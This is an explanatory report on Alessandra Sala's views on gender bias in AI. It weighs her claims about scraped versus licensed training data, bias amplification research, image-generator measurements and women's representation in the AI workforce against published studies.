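# Alessandra Sala's arguments on gender bias in AI systems and data

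## Who Alessandra Sala is and what she argues

Alessandra Sala is an Italian computer scientist who directs AI and data science at Shutterstock, which licenses stock photographs, video and music and also sells them for training AI models. She is global president of Women in AI, a non-profit that promotes the inclusion of women in the field, and co-chairs Women4Ethical AI, UNESCO's expert platform for putting the gender provisions of its AI ethics recommendation into practice. In interviews and talks, she traces bias in AI to the data, design choices and the narrow range of people who build the systems. She proposes representative data, diverse teams, audits and accountability as remedies. Much of her argument concerns bias and diversity in general rather than gender specifically.

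### Career and current roles

Sala began as a researcher on networks. FBK Magazine's *Alessandra Sala*, a short profile linked to a webinar series of March 2021, lists her fields as social network analysis, data privacy and distributed algorithms in graph theory. A graph here is a set of points with links between them, such as people and their friendships, and a distributed algorithm divides the work of analysing it among many computers. Privacy is a concern because a map of who knows whom can expose people even after the names are removed.

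After a doctorate at the University of Salerno, Sala took a research post in California, where she contributed to several proposals funded by the US National Science Foundation. In 2011 she won a Cisco Research Award, as Silicon Republic reported. In 2012 she joined the Dublin laboratory of Bell Labs, the research organisation now owned by Nokia. *‘In AI, diversity is not just an option, it’s a necessity’* (Corcoran, 2025) describes her rise there from a research role on what people then called "big data" to global head of analytics research. She also contributed to Nokia's AI ethics advisory board, according to UNITAR's undated biography, *Ms. Alessandra Sala*.

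Bell Labs then began to cut the number of its laboratories. Sala wanted to stay in Dublin, where she had commitments to Women in AI and government programmes, and she moved to Shutterstock. She was a director there by March 2021. The company still listed her as senior director of AI and data science on 27 August 2026, in Shutterstock's *Dr. Alessandra Sala Named to the 2026 TIME100 AI List* (2026).

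She has taken on other positions alongside that job. In 2021 she was chief ambassador of the Irish branch of Women in AI. By July 2023 she was president of the whole organisation, according to AI for Good's *Ensuring AI…doesn’t leave anyone behind* (2023), an account of a conversation at a United Nations technology summit in Geneva. AIwire (2023) reported that UNESCO launched Women4Ethical AI in April 2023, with Sala and Gabriela Ramos, then a UNESCO assistant director-general, as co-chairs. Sala appears to still be president of Women in AI and co-chair of Women4Ethical AI, since Globethics' *Gendering AI* (2026), the announcement of a panel in Geneva on 7 July 2026, lists her in both positions.

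Sala's standards work is harder to date. In a 2024 MIT Sloan Management Review podcast interview, *Ethically Sourced Creativity*, she said that she had most recently begun chairing a collaboration on AI and multimedia among standards bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), ISO and IEC. The collaboration works on authenticity, which covers watermarks, copyright, and defences against deepfakes (AI-made images, sound or video that pass for real). ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from 2025, still lists her as chair. Shutterstock's August 2026 release mentions her work with the same three bodies but not the chair role, so I could not confirm that she still holds it in late 2026.

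TIME magazine included her in its 2026 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, under the heading TIME's *Alessandra Sala* (2026).

### Training data and gender bias

Training data are the examples an AI model learns from. For an image generator, they are pictures with captions. In one common method, developers add random noise to a picture and have the model predict the noise, using the caption as a guide. A program measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model has learned statistical links between words and visual features, and it can generate a picture from pure noise and a new caption.

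If nine in ten pictures captioned "nurse" show a woman, the output that best fits those examples is usually a woman, even though nobody wrote a rule that nurses are women. CEPIC's *Shutterstock on Why Photographers Remain Vital in the Age of AI* (2025), a trade body's summary of an interview with Sala, reports her more general point that models learn from patterns in their data and risk stagnation and bias without fresh and diverse photographs.

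Gender bias in AI is a systematic difference in how a system treats, portrays or serves people of different genders. If someone asks an image generator for a hundred pictures of a chief executive and ninety-five show men, that is unequal portrayal. The fault is in the whole set rather than any single picture, since plenty of chief executives are men. Judging the set faulty requires a target, such as the actual share of women among chief executives or an equal split. Representative data are data that match the stated target, so whether a collection of photographs is representative can depend on the target chosen.

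Unequal error is easier to score because there is a right answer. In an invented example, a program that turns speech into text gets 5 words in 100 wrong for men and 12 in 100 wrong for women. If men supply 80% of the test recordings, and all recordings are equally long, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 12, or 6.4 words in 100. That looks respectable even though the error rate for women is more than twice the rate for men, which is why auditors report results for each group separately. The stakes depend on how the system is used. UN Women's *How AI reinforces gender bias* (2025), an interview with the responsible-AI specialist Zinnya del Villar, opens by naming hiring decisions and healthcare diagnoses as areas where biased training data can amplify inequality.

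### The argument in outline

Sala argues that skewed data, poor design choices and narrow teams lead to biased systems. She presents representative data, diverse teams and audits as ways to address those causes, and accountability as a way to make companies and governments answer for the result. She made these points on separate occasions to different audiences, and joining them into one argument is this report's inference.

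Sala's most specific comments on data are about scraping, which means collecting content from the internet automatically, usually without reviewing or licensing each item. In the MIT Sloan Management Review interview, she said that models built this way inherit plagiarism, violent content and bias "that is uncontrolled", because nobody has looked at every example. She added that viewing 800 million images for one second each would take 44 years. Without a break it would take about 25 years, so her figure must allow for rest or be mistaken. Either way, no person can check a collection of that size, and the largest training sets run to billions of items. She is talking about bias of any kind here, and doesn't mention gender when discussing scraped data in that interview.

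She says less about design. At the Geneva summit in 2023 she described two checks at Shutterstock, one of the data for diversity and one of the finished model: "we audit the model so we mitigate bias and discrimination". The second check makes most sense if developers can also introduce or worsen bias while they build the model, for example through what they choose to optimise or test. If all bias came from the data, the first check would in principle be enough. This is an inference from her remarks, which again mentioned diversity and discrimination without singling out gender.

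She speaks most directly about women when she discusses who works in AI. In a 2024 talk in Dublin, reported by Business & Finance, she said that the technology sector lacks women and other minority groups and that much remains to be done despite progress. In 2020 she told Silicon Republic that merely stating the problem "doesn't move the needle", and she told Corcoran that an instruction to hire more women fails when the pipeline of education and early jobs does not supply them. These claims are about the workforce, and a shortage of women engineers does not by itself show that a team with more women will build a system with less gender bias.

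Sala's remedies also mix the specific and the general. She told the Geneva audience that Shutterstock funds people from marginalised communities "to bring their views into the data". As she described it, this funding may include women but is not a gender programme. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that she wished AI had more of a governance structure, like aviation, where safety comes first. AIwire reported that at the launch of Women4Ethical AI she called for a commitment to implement ethical recommendations as a way to protect human rights. In these remarks she does not specify who should be accountable to whom when an audit finds a gap between women and men.

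Sala also discussed deepfakes in the Dublin talk. She described a journalist from the Middle East whom someone had attacked with non-consensual content depicting her with her boss. The journalist's parents, children and other relatives saw it. The harm was severe, but a person using AI against a woman is a different problem from a system that works differently for women and men, and representative training data would do little to prevent such attacks.

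### The Internet Governance Forum session of 2023

The event most directly on the subject would have been a session at the 2023 Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the United Nations' yearly meeting on internet policy. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, proposed a 90-minute round table called "AI and Gender: preventing bias, promoting equality". The proposal on the IGF website lists Sala as one of five speakers. She and Ivana Bartoletti of the Women Leading in AI Network were to join online, while the EU's ambassador for gender and diversity was to attend in person.

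There is no sign that the session took place. It was number 40 among the town hall proposals that the IGF (2023) was still evaluating, but number 40 is not among the town halls that the IGF (2023) selected. The session's page has no date, room, transcript or report. The organisers may have moved the discussion to another format, but there is no record of that, so there are no remarks by Sala to quote.

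The proposal's text cannot substitute for them. Its claim that research shows "unambiguously" that gender biases are ingrained in AI data sets is in the Council of Europe's words. The same sentence appears in the Council of Europe's *AI and Gender* (2023), the page for a webinar of the same title that the organisation held on 19 April 2023. Bartoletti spoke at that webinar but Sala did not, although the shared title makes it easy to assume she did.

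### The record and her employer's interest

Sala has made her arguments about gender bias in interviews, panels, talks and company statements. No long treatise by her on the subject has been found, and public records of her appearances often give little detail. Arborus (2025), a French organisation that promotes equality at work, allotted her three minutes in its programme for the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris to present the work of an advisory group on gender and AI. The ITU's report on its 2025 panel about women in AI gives the speakers' joint conclusions but no individual remarks. Sala rarely says which measure of fairness she means or what proportions would make data representative, perhaps because short formats favour slogans over definitions.

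Several of the fuller accounts also come from organisations with a stake in her message. PwC sponsored the series in which Corcoran's profile appeared. Shutterstock sponsored the Geneva summit whose organisers wrote up her remarks. Her own organisation's Irish team wrote Women in AI (2024), an admiring account of her keynote at the Diversity in Tech Awards in Dublin. The MIT Sloan Management Review interview is the most useful of the longer texts because it is a transcript and one host, Sam Ransbotham, pressed her on how Shutterstock pays its contributors. But nobody asked her for evidence that the company's data produce less biased models.

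That omission matters because Shutterstock sells training data. Sala said in the interview, "We sell those data to big AI companies or startups". She described a library of 825 million items and called the company a "go-to place" for anyone who wants to build a safe generative model (one that produces new images or other content). When she warns that scraped data carry uncontrolled bias, she is also describing a weakness of a competing and often cheaper source of training data. She does not hide the connection, and argues that ethical conduct has brought the company a larger return.

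Sala's warning could be true despite the commercial interest behind it, but her claims about Shutterstock's own library and audits need support from outside the company. Her remarks on hiring and education have less to do with what it sells. The sales argument also has a gap, because the checks she listed for the library cover only quality, intellectual property, violence and nudity. A photograph can pass all of them, with its photographer paid and its licence in order, and still repeat the stereotype of a male surgeon with a female nurse. Sala partly concedes this when she explains "uplift", the part of Shutterstock's TRUST commitments on AI that concerns opportunities for diverse photographers. She said its purpose is to supply the diversity "that sometimes is lacking in those large collections of data".

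## How bias enters through data and design choices

Sala objects to scraped data because nobody has reviewed all of it, and she contrasts it with Shutterstock's own library. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that contributors from 150 countries had filled the library over 20 years and that the company reviews every piece.

### Scraped and reviewed collections

Sala's figure of 44 years to view 800 million images assumes a single viewer. It fits someone who looks at one image a second for about 14 hours a day, which may be what she had in mind. Shutterstock's 825 million items, spread over 20 years, average about 113,000 a day. At one second each, four people could view each day's items in an eight-hour shift. Proper review takes longer, but a company that wants it can hire more people.

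Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the people in a scraped collection of about 400 million captioned images. One program found the people in each picture, and a second marked them as male, female, mixed or unclear. Two people checked 648 images and found none in which the program had confused a man with a woman, though it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. Of roughly 200 million detected figures, about 42% were men and 35% women. Men also appeared with crime-related captions 57% more often than their share of the collection would predict, so the skew does not always work against women.

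The team then tested whether the skew reaches the models. For more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in the pictures whose captions used the word. They compared this with the share of women in about 100 pictures per word from each of two early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. A straight line through the results accounted for about 64% of the variation between words. This is good evidence for Sala's view that models pick up the patterns in their data, though it is limited because the two generators were trained on parts of a larger, related collection. A good fit also shows only which words lean male or female compared with others, because the fit would be just as good if a model shifted every word 20 points towards men.

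Researchers can therefore examine scraped data, and those who examined this collection found the kind of skew that Sala warns about. There appears to be no published study that directly tests whether reviewed data do better by training the same model on a scraped collection and on Shutterstock's library and comparing the resulting images.

### Paying contributors

Payment also influences which pictures photographers choose to make. Sala described three ways to share money with the people whose work trains a model. Shutterstock uses the volume method, which pays people according to how many items they have supplied. Under the similarity method, when a customer generates a picture of a cup, the money goes to people who supplied pictures of cups. Sala rejects this method because she thinks a model can draw a cup only if it has also learned about everything else. The popularity method pays the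 most to people whose work sells best.

Suppose two contributors have 100 images each. Customers have downloaded the first person's images 900 times and the second person's 100 times, and the company has $1,000 to share. If the company pays by volume, each contributor gets $500. If it pays by popularity, the first gets $900 and the second gets $100, although the model learned from the same number of images from each.

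Sala rejects popularity "through the lens of diversity", saying that popular work does not fully represent the world's cultures and preferences and that the rich get richer under this method. She was not speaking specifically of gender, but one can infer that her reasoning would extend to it if buyers preferred pictures of male surgeons, since photographers would then earn less from pictures of female surgeons.

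Ransbotham pointed out that under payment by volume, a contributor could flood the library with ugly pictures of cups. Sala agreed, and said that the company screens out duplicates and near-duplicates before training. She also said it was considering paying by quality, which would include diversity. For now, payment by volume does little to help or harm gender balance, because contributors earn the same for a picture of a male surgeon as for one of a female surgeon, however many of each the library already has.

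### Search results ranked by past downloads

Image search also reinforces existing popularity. Barnett (2021) explained in *How Getty and Shutterstock are combating algorithmic bias* that most image search engines favour pictures that users have downloaded before. A picture near the top attracts more downloads, which keep it near the top. As a result, a library can add thousands of photographs of women in charge that customers may rarely see.

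Andrea Gagliano, head of data science at the rival library Getty Images, acknowledged to Barnett that downloads of stereotyped pictures shape later results for many users. Shutterstock's chief product officer, Meghan Schoen, emphasized tagging. Contributors write their own keywords, and the company was teaching them to use inclusive language. She added that it kept reviewing its search function for bias. Better tags help a customer who searches for "female engineer", but they don't determine whose pictures appear first in a search for "engineer".

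Two University of Washington studies examined gender bias in general web search. The first, described in *Who's a CEO?* (Langston, 2015), covered the top 100 Google images for each of 45 occupations in July 2013. Women made up 11% of the people shown for "CEO" but 27% of US chief executives, and 25% of those shown for "author" but 56% of actual authors. Some results overrepresented women, who made up 64% of the telemarketers shown but half of those employed. For nearly half the occupations, the share of women in the images was within five percentage points of the workforce figure, which surprised one of the researchers.

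The team also asked volunteers to estimate how many women worked in an occupation. Two weeks later, the volunteers saw manipulated search results and estimated again. The images accounted for about 7% of the second estimate, a small effect from one exposure. The study did not test whether the effect lasted.

By 2022 Google had said it had fixed the problem. In a follow-up reported by the University of Washington, Yunhe Feng, Chirag Shah and colleagues collected the top 200 images for 10 occupations from Google, Baidu, Naver and Yandex. The share of women in results for "CEO" now matched workforce figures, but searching for "CEO United States" returned fewer women. The researchers tried three ways of reordering the results: a random shuffle, a shuffle that took account of relevance, and one that followed official workforce statistics. All three reduced large skews, but only the last helped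 where the skew was already small, as with truck drivers. The available pictures did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the ranking rule.

### The Create Fund

Sala's remedy for biased data is a reviewed, licensed library and paid work for artists from underrepresented groups. Shutterstock supports these artists through the Create Fund, which is separate from the Contributor Fund that pays people whose work trained the company's models. It launched the Create Fund in December 2020 with $300,000 in grants and the stated aim of filling gaps in the library (Shutterstock, 2020). In March 2021 it added "Through Their Eyes", a $10,000 grant for female and non-binary artists and the most explicitly gendered part of the fund (Shutterstock, 2021). Shutterstock was still advertising for applicants in 2024 on its *The Create Fund* page.

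There seems to be no published measurement of the Contributor Fund's effect on gender balance. When Shutterstock announced the TRUST commitments, it said it had paid hundreds of thousands of artists through the fund, but that number does not show who appears in the pictures.

The grants are also small relative to the size of the library. One per cent of 825 million items is 8.25 million, and $300,000 would pay less than four cents for each. Grants on that scale can't shift the overall balance, but they could help with a rare subject. If a library had 200 pictures of female welders, another 300 would make a real difference to what a model learns about welders.

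### Whether balanced data is enough

Even if the fund, or something much larger, produced a balanced library, a model trained on it could still be biased, because training can add to the skew in the data. Researchers call this bias amplification. Sala made a similar point about bias in general in *Is AI killing stock photography or saving It?*, a 2025 interview on Computerworld's Today in Tech, where she said that image generators "naturally amplify bias".

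Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, gave the effect a formula. For an activity such as cooking, the bias score towards women is:

b(cooking, woman) = cooking images with a woman ÷ (cooking images with a woman + cooking images with a man)

Amplification is the score in the model's predictions minus the score in the training data. In the researchers' collection of labelled photographs, women were the cooks in 66% of the training images and 84% of the predictions, an amplification of 18 points. To calculate the average, the researchers used each activity's score for the gender it already leaned towards. The average was much smaller, at 5.0 points across activities and 3.6 points across objects in a second collection. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, so the word "naturally" overstates the effect, at least for these models.

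A model can amplify a skew in its training data because developers usually reward accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that two thirds of the cooks in the training data are women and the model can see the cook's gender in only half the pictures. In the other half, it will be right most often if it always guesses "woman". It then predicts women in two thirds of the clear pictures and all of the unclear ones, or about 83% overall. Zhao and colleagues required the predicted proportions to stay close to those in the training data, which cut amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

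An equal split should remove the incentive to guess one way. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested this with a measure that they called leakage. They trained a second program, the "attacker", to guess whether a photograph showed a man or a woman from nothing but the list of objects or activities in it. If the labels carry no information about gender, the attacker is right about 50% of the time. They ran it on the correct labels, with random errors added to match the model's accuracy, and then on the model's own output. The difference is the amplification:

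amplification = leakage from the model − leakage from equally accurate labels

On the object collection, the attacker scored 70.5% on the model's output and 60.5% on the labels, a gap of about 10 points. The researchers then discarded images until men and women appeared about equally often with each object, and trained again. The scores fell to 63.2% and 52.9%, but the gap was still about 10 points. For activities, the gap was 20.5 points before balancing and 21.6 after.

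Wang and colleagues attribute bias amplification to features that nobody labelled. Even if a collection shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, a model can learn to associate children with cooking if they often appear in the cooking pictures. If children also appear more often with women across the collection, the model will then report cooking too often for women. When the researchers trained the model to discard signs of gender from its internal representation, amplification fell by 53% to 67% and accuracy fell by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

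The title is fair, but balancing did reduce leakage from the object model by seven points, even though the gap stayed the same. It also cut the number of men in that collection from 16,225 to 3,078, which made the model less accurate. The attacker saw the model's detailed scores but only yes-or-no labels from the data, so some of the gap may reflect the extra detail in the scores. Both studies concern older image-recognition programs, so their numbers don't apply directly to image generators.

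Design choices can introduce bias that has little to do with how balanced the data is. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2021, Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi described Gild, a hiring platform that ranked programmers partly by how much time they spent sharing code online. Women do more unpaid care work and have less time to share code, so the score put them at a disadvantage. Adding more women to the data would not have fixed this, because the problem was what the developers chose to count. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) also distinguishes systems that need more representative data from those that need a change in what they predict.

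Developers can also intervene after training. Sala told Today in Tech that Shutterstock puts a layer of software between the customer and the image generator. This layer rewrites requests to reduce risk and checks the pictures before delivery. Such a layer could balance a skewed model's output by changing "a surgeon" to "a female surgeon" half the time. Sala did not say whether Shutterstock's does this.

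### Measurements of current models

Sala said in the same interview that commercial models were improving on bias and diversity but issues remained. Recent measurements of image generators are less encouraging, though most cover open models. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images with four versions of Stable Diffusion, using 20 occupations and five gender-neutral phrasings. Face-analysis software classed 76.4% of the people as men. Even in ten occupations the researchers had grouped as historically female, it classed 57.6% as men.

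Gupta and Brown also compared the images with the US workforce. Women's share of the images was below their share of the workforce by an average of 27 percentage points in the oldest version, 31 in the third (SDXL) and 20 in the newest, SD 3 Medium. The gap was among the widest for hair stylists, where women made up 92% of the workforce but 31% of SDXL's images. They call this difference an "amplification gap", but they compared the images with the workforce rather than the training data, so it doesn't show how much bias the models added. SD 3 Medium dates from 2024, and newer generators may behave differently. In a small comparison on five heavily stereotyped occupations, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 produced 68.5% men, compared with 84.5% for Stable Diffusion.

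The direction of the skew also depends on the model. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), which compares how six open image models depict hospital professions, reports rigid male dominance in SDXL and Alibaba's Qwen-Image, while FLUX.1-dev produced mostly women in most roles. Adding "corporate" to the prompt brought more men, and adding "beautiful" brought more women. Developers working from broadly similar internet data can evidently produce models with quite different results, although the comparison can't separate the effects of their data choices from those of their training choices.

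Counting how many women appear in a dataset doesn't reveal all of its gender bias. Dylan Walsh, writing for the University of California, described research by Solène Delecourt, Douglas Guilbeault and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan on online content and language models. They found that women consistently appeared younger than men across 3,495 occupational and social categories, especially in high-status jobs. A dataset could therefore include equal numbers of male and female executives and still make the women look more junior.

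In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six language models the opening of a children's story about a talking animal of unstated gender and asked them to continue it. They varied the animal and the setting and collected 23,800 stories. For comparison, they used 1,327 people's answers to a nearly identical task, which was always set at a river.

| Stories | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine per feminine |
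|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all settings | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% | about 19 |
| Six models, river only | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% | about 11 |
| People, river only | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | about 3 |

The researchers say that the models were six times less likely than people to create a feminine character. The factor is closer to five for river stories alone, which is the fairer comparison. The models used fewer masculine characters than people did in those stories, and almost no feminine ones. Nield (2026), in *'Virtually Absent'*, cites an analysis of 300 popular children's books in which male animals appeared twice as often as female ones.

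Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to avoid gender as a precaution against bias. This is a guess, because they could only observe the models from outside, but it is plausible because two OpenAI models differed. GPT-4o made 40.2% of its animals masculine, and the later GPT-5.1 made 65.2%. If the guess is right, a measure against bias helped to remove female characters, and more balanced training data alone might not bring them back.

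The reader's gender can also affect the stories a model writes. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), from November, examines how stories change when only the word "daughter" or "son" differs in the request. It reports that such cues repeatedly tie some children to particular possibilities and make others less visible. It also cites earlier work that found no significant correlation between standard bias scores and bias in longer texts, so a model that scores well on a standard test may still write stereotyped stories.

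### The figure of 133 AI systems

These studies measure particular models on particular tasks. Campaigners often prefer a single number for AI as a whole, and the most common one is misleading. UN Women's *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people*, from June 2026, opens with a study of 133 AI systems in which 44% showed gender bias, but gives no date or author for the study. Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* (2026) and a UN Women explainer both attribute it to the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership.

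The 44% figure comes from Smith and Rustagi's 2021 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They had analysed "around 133 biased systems" dating from 1988 onwards, of which 59 showed gender bias. The accompanying spreadsheet, Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender & Leadership's *Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, is labelled a tracker of documented examples, so every system in the sample was there because someone had already documented bias in it. The 44% is therefore the share of known biased systems that showed gender bias, not an estimate of how common gender bias is among AI systems in general. It also predates today's generative AI systems.

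News coverage repeated the number without the qualification. Carmo's UN News article, *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*, cited it as evidence that the problem is "widespread". Business Standard's *AI's Missing Inclusivity* (2026) wrongly attributed the study to UN Women and wrongly described the 133 systems as generative AI.

UN Women's article also says that about 20% of sentence completions by language models were sexist or misogynistic. The figure probably comes from *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (van Niekerk, 2024), a study for UNESCO and a partner institute, though this is unconfirmed. The study covered GPT-2, ChatGPT and Llama 2, which newer models have long since surpassed.

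### What representative data should match

Sala wants data that represent the world fairly, but the data could match at least three things: today's workforce, the population, or an equal split between genders. For women and men, the last two are nearly the same, since each group is about half of the population. They differ for non-binary people, who would appear rarely in data matched to the population but a third of the time in data split equally three ways.

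Matching the workforce often conflicts with showing equal numbers of men and women. Gupta and Brown's stereotype score measures a model's distance from an even split, and their gap measures its distance from the workforce. In the US, 87% of nurses are women, so a model that draws half its nurses as women has a stereotype score of 0 but a gap of 37 points. Raising the share of women to 87% closes the gap but raises the stereotype score to 37. No model can score 0 on both measures for nurses, so a developer has to choose between them.

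Even workforce figures are a less reliable benchmark than they appear. Gupta and Brown used 46% women as their benchmark for "cleaner", an average of janitors, at about 29%, and maids and housekeepers, at about 89%. Their models drew 8% to 20% women, which is too few by any of these figures, but the shortfall ranges from 9 to 81 points depending on the model and which job "cleaner" is taken to mean. "Scientist" is similarly ambiguous, since women are about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. The figures are also American, while people use these models worldwide.

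The right target probably depends on the use. A picture meant to document who does a job today should match the gender balance of the workforce. That would be a poor rule for a careers poster, because it would repeat the imbalance the poster may be meant to change. For talking bears there is no workforce to match, and Finkley and colleagues ask for a more equal spread of genders that still leaves room for ambiguity.

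In her remarks on popularity, Sala said that what sells is "not the full representation of our world", which suggests a target closer to the population than to the market. She did not apply this to women and men or give a figure. Shutterstock could therefore call its images of surgeons representative if 22% of the surgeons shown were women, which is women's share of US surgeons in Gupta and Brown's figures, or only if 50% were.

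## Who builds the systems

Someone at a company has to choose the data, the tests and the target its pictures should match. Sala thinks that people who share one perspective choose badly because they overlook harms to people unlike themselves. She told Silicon Republic that many designs in medicine and transport have disadvantaged or even harmed people their makers had not considered. She gave no specific cases, but a familiar one is the crash-test dummy, which for decades had the build of an average man, so engineers learned little from crash tests about the risk to women.

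Sala presents her own department as a better model. In *How Shutterstock Is Building Ethical AI*, an undated interview that Shutterstock published about its own work, she said that one of its data science teams had reached "a record 40/60 gender balance" (presumably 40% women), well ahead of the industry. She also counts nationality and education as diversity, and mentioned colleagues from four continents and some with backgrounds in astronomy or neuroscience.

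Forty per cent is high. *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026), compiled by the campaigning group WomenTech Network, puts women at 30.5% of AI professionals on LinkedIn worldwide in 2024. But a single team is weak evidence about a company. If 30% of a company's AI staff are women and it assigns people to teams of ten at random, about 35% of the teams will have four or more women. If it has five such teams, there is about an 88% chance that at least one will be 40% women or more. Shutterstock's rival Getty Images reports in IMD's *Why we should cherish women over 50* that 50% of its data scientists are women. Both companies supplied their own figures, and neither included a measurement of bias in the models these people built.

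### The shortage of trained women

Sala once thought women's networks were "a waste of time", because male professors had mentored her well and her research teams had accepted her. She changed her mind when she learned how different other women's careers had been. She still doubts that meeting and sharing experiences is enough. She told Silicon Republic that people had spent 15 years connecting women and showing them role models, and the situation in large companies was still "dramatic".

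Sala's research on networks also changed whom she tried to help. Well-connected members of a network tend to gain new connections fastest, and she realised that she was giving her free time to people already at the top of their careers. She decided to help people who had never imagined working in technology instead.

Sala's doubts about telling companies to hire more women go back to Bell Labs, where she heard this instruction early on. She told Corcoran that "the problem was that there were none". In the Shutterstock interview, she also criticised the industry's focus on a "gender index", which measures the balance between women and men. She called it critically important but said it "only measures the symptoms, instead of the causes".

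Suppose a company reports that 20% of its engineers are women. The number could be the same whether few women applied, the company rejected many who did, or many joined and then left. Sala is right that the index can't be used to distinguish these causes. For the same reason, we can't conclude from a shortage of women at Bell Labs that education was the main cause.

### Courses and mentors

Sala's remedy is to train more women. She helped launch Ireland's first national master's programme in AI with the Irish government and ML Labs, a publicly funded centre for research training in machine learning. She then noticed that many women with jobs and families could not commit to two years of part-time study, so she and her partners created a three-month course that leads to a smaller qualification. Seo and Chung give a similar reason for making courses shorter in *When AI Met Gender*, a 2026 report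 from King's College London. They write that unpaid care leaves women less time to learn new skills, including how to use AI.

She also puts students in small groups with a mentor, where they can try things and fail without embarrassment. She says this is needed because adults let boys fall and hurt themselves in the playground but stop girls from taking the same risks, so boys get more practice at experimenting. This is a broad generalisation, and she offered Corcoran no research to support it. The groups could still help beginners of any gender who are afraid of looking foolish.

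Sala said that women made up 40% of the short course's participants in 2025, the year of the interview. WomenTech Network puts women's share of enrolments in generative AI courses on the teaching platform Coursera at 36% worldwide in 2025, and at 42% among learners whose employers sponsored them. Sala's figure is therefore respectable but not exceptional. It covers everyone who took part, not just those who finished or found work in AI. A figure for the master's programme would help to show whether the shorter format attracted more women, but she gave none.

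### Hiring, promotion and retention

More training would help less if companies passed over qualified women or failed to keep them. Estimates of women's share of AI work vary because researchers count different groups. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general said women made up 26% of the data and AI workforce (United Nations, 2026). That month UN Women put their share at 30% of AI professionals and 16% of research roles, according to The Hitavada's *Only 30 pc professionals in AI are women* (2026). The figures below come from WomenTech Network and from CIO Dive's summary of an August 2026 LinkedIn study.

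| Group counted | Place and year | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AI professionals on LinkedIn | US, 2025 | 34.3% |
| New hires into AI roles | US, 2025 | 26% |
| New hires into non-AI roles | US, 2025 | 50% |
| New hires as "member of technical staff" | US, 2025 | 18% |
| New doctorates in AI research | US, 2024 | 17.3% |
| Top AI executives at AI companies | 27 countries, 2026 | 13% |

Some hiring data supports Sala. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) explains that AI labs often give the title "member of technical staff" to people who combine research and engineering. Women received 51 of the 295 American doctorates in AI research in 2024, and they made up almost the same share of hires with this title. If labs recruit mainly from these graduates, they are hiring women at about the rate that universities train them. The comparison is rough, because many AI researchers have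 doctorates in other subjects and many engineers have none.

Other figures are harder to explain by a lack of training. Carrier Management (2026) reported that, in the LinkedIn study, women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% at other companies. Both kinds of company recruit from the same profession, so a shortage of trained women should affect both. The supply of trained women has also grown. According to the World Economic Forum (2025), women's share of people listing AI engineering skills on LinkedIn rose from 23.5% in 2018 to 29.4% in early 2025. Women may also be more likely than men to leave such skills off their profiles. Yet WomenTech Network reports that women's share of people with the job title "member of technical staff" fell from 23% in 2021 to 19% in May 2026, though part of that fall could come from more companies adopting the title.

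There is better evidence that evaluators treat women differently. In *Decoding Gender Bias*, Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2024) analysed 60,000 mock video interviews on a practice platform for software engineers. Interviewers rated women's code and problem solving 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's on average, and an automated measure of coding performance explained only half of the gap. In an experiment without the video interaction, the researchers found no detectable gap, whether or not evaluators knew the programmer's gender. This suggests that the gap comes from something about the personal encounter rather than a fixed belief that women write worse code.

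A gap of that size is small for one interview but matters more when a company takes only the best-rated candidates. If ratings followed a bell curve and the company accepted the top 5% of men, about 3.9% of women would meet the same standard. If women were 30% of applicants, they would be about 25% of those accepted. In this invented example, the shortage of women applicants does more than the ratings to keep women's share below half, but the ratings reduce it further, and people face many such judgements during a career.

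Retention is harder to assess. The World Economic Forum calls it a continuing challenge in technology, and CIO Dive cites a 2024 report by Zeki Research in which women received 30% less visibility and recognition than their peers as their careers progressed. According to The Persistent, LinkedIn's analysts found that women's share of top executive jobs was about 15 percentage points lower than their share of more junior ones, after accounting for country and type of role. Women may be leaving, employers may be passing them over, or the gap may reflect how few women entered the field decades ago. Researchers would need to follow the same people for years to separate these explanations.

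### Experiments on programmers

Whether women are missing because of education or employers, Sala's argument also assumes that their presence would make AI less biased. In the most direct test, *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked about 400 machine-learning engineers, 29% of them women, to write programs that predicted people's maths scores from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. Most of the engineers were taking an intensive university course, and 60 were experienced freelancers. The programs then made 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

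The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups. The first received training data with realistic gaps in who was included, and the second received data without those gaps. The third and fourth received the data with gaps and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the fourth also received a short, simple guide to correcting for the gaps. To test for gender bias directly, the researchers also had the engineers' programs score candidates identical except for gender.

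Flawed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who received it worked longer and responded more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The guide reduced bias among engineers who understood it. Most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

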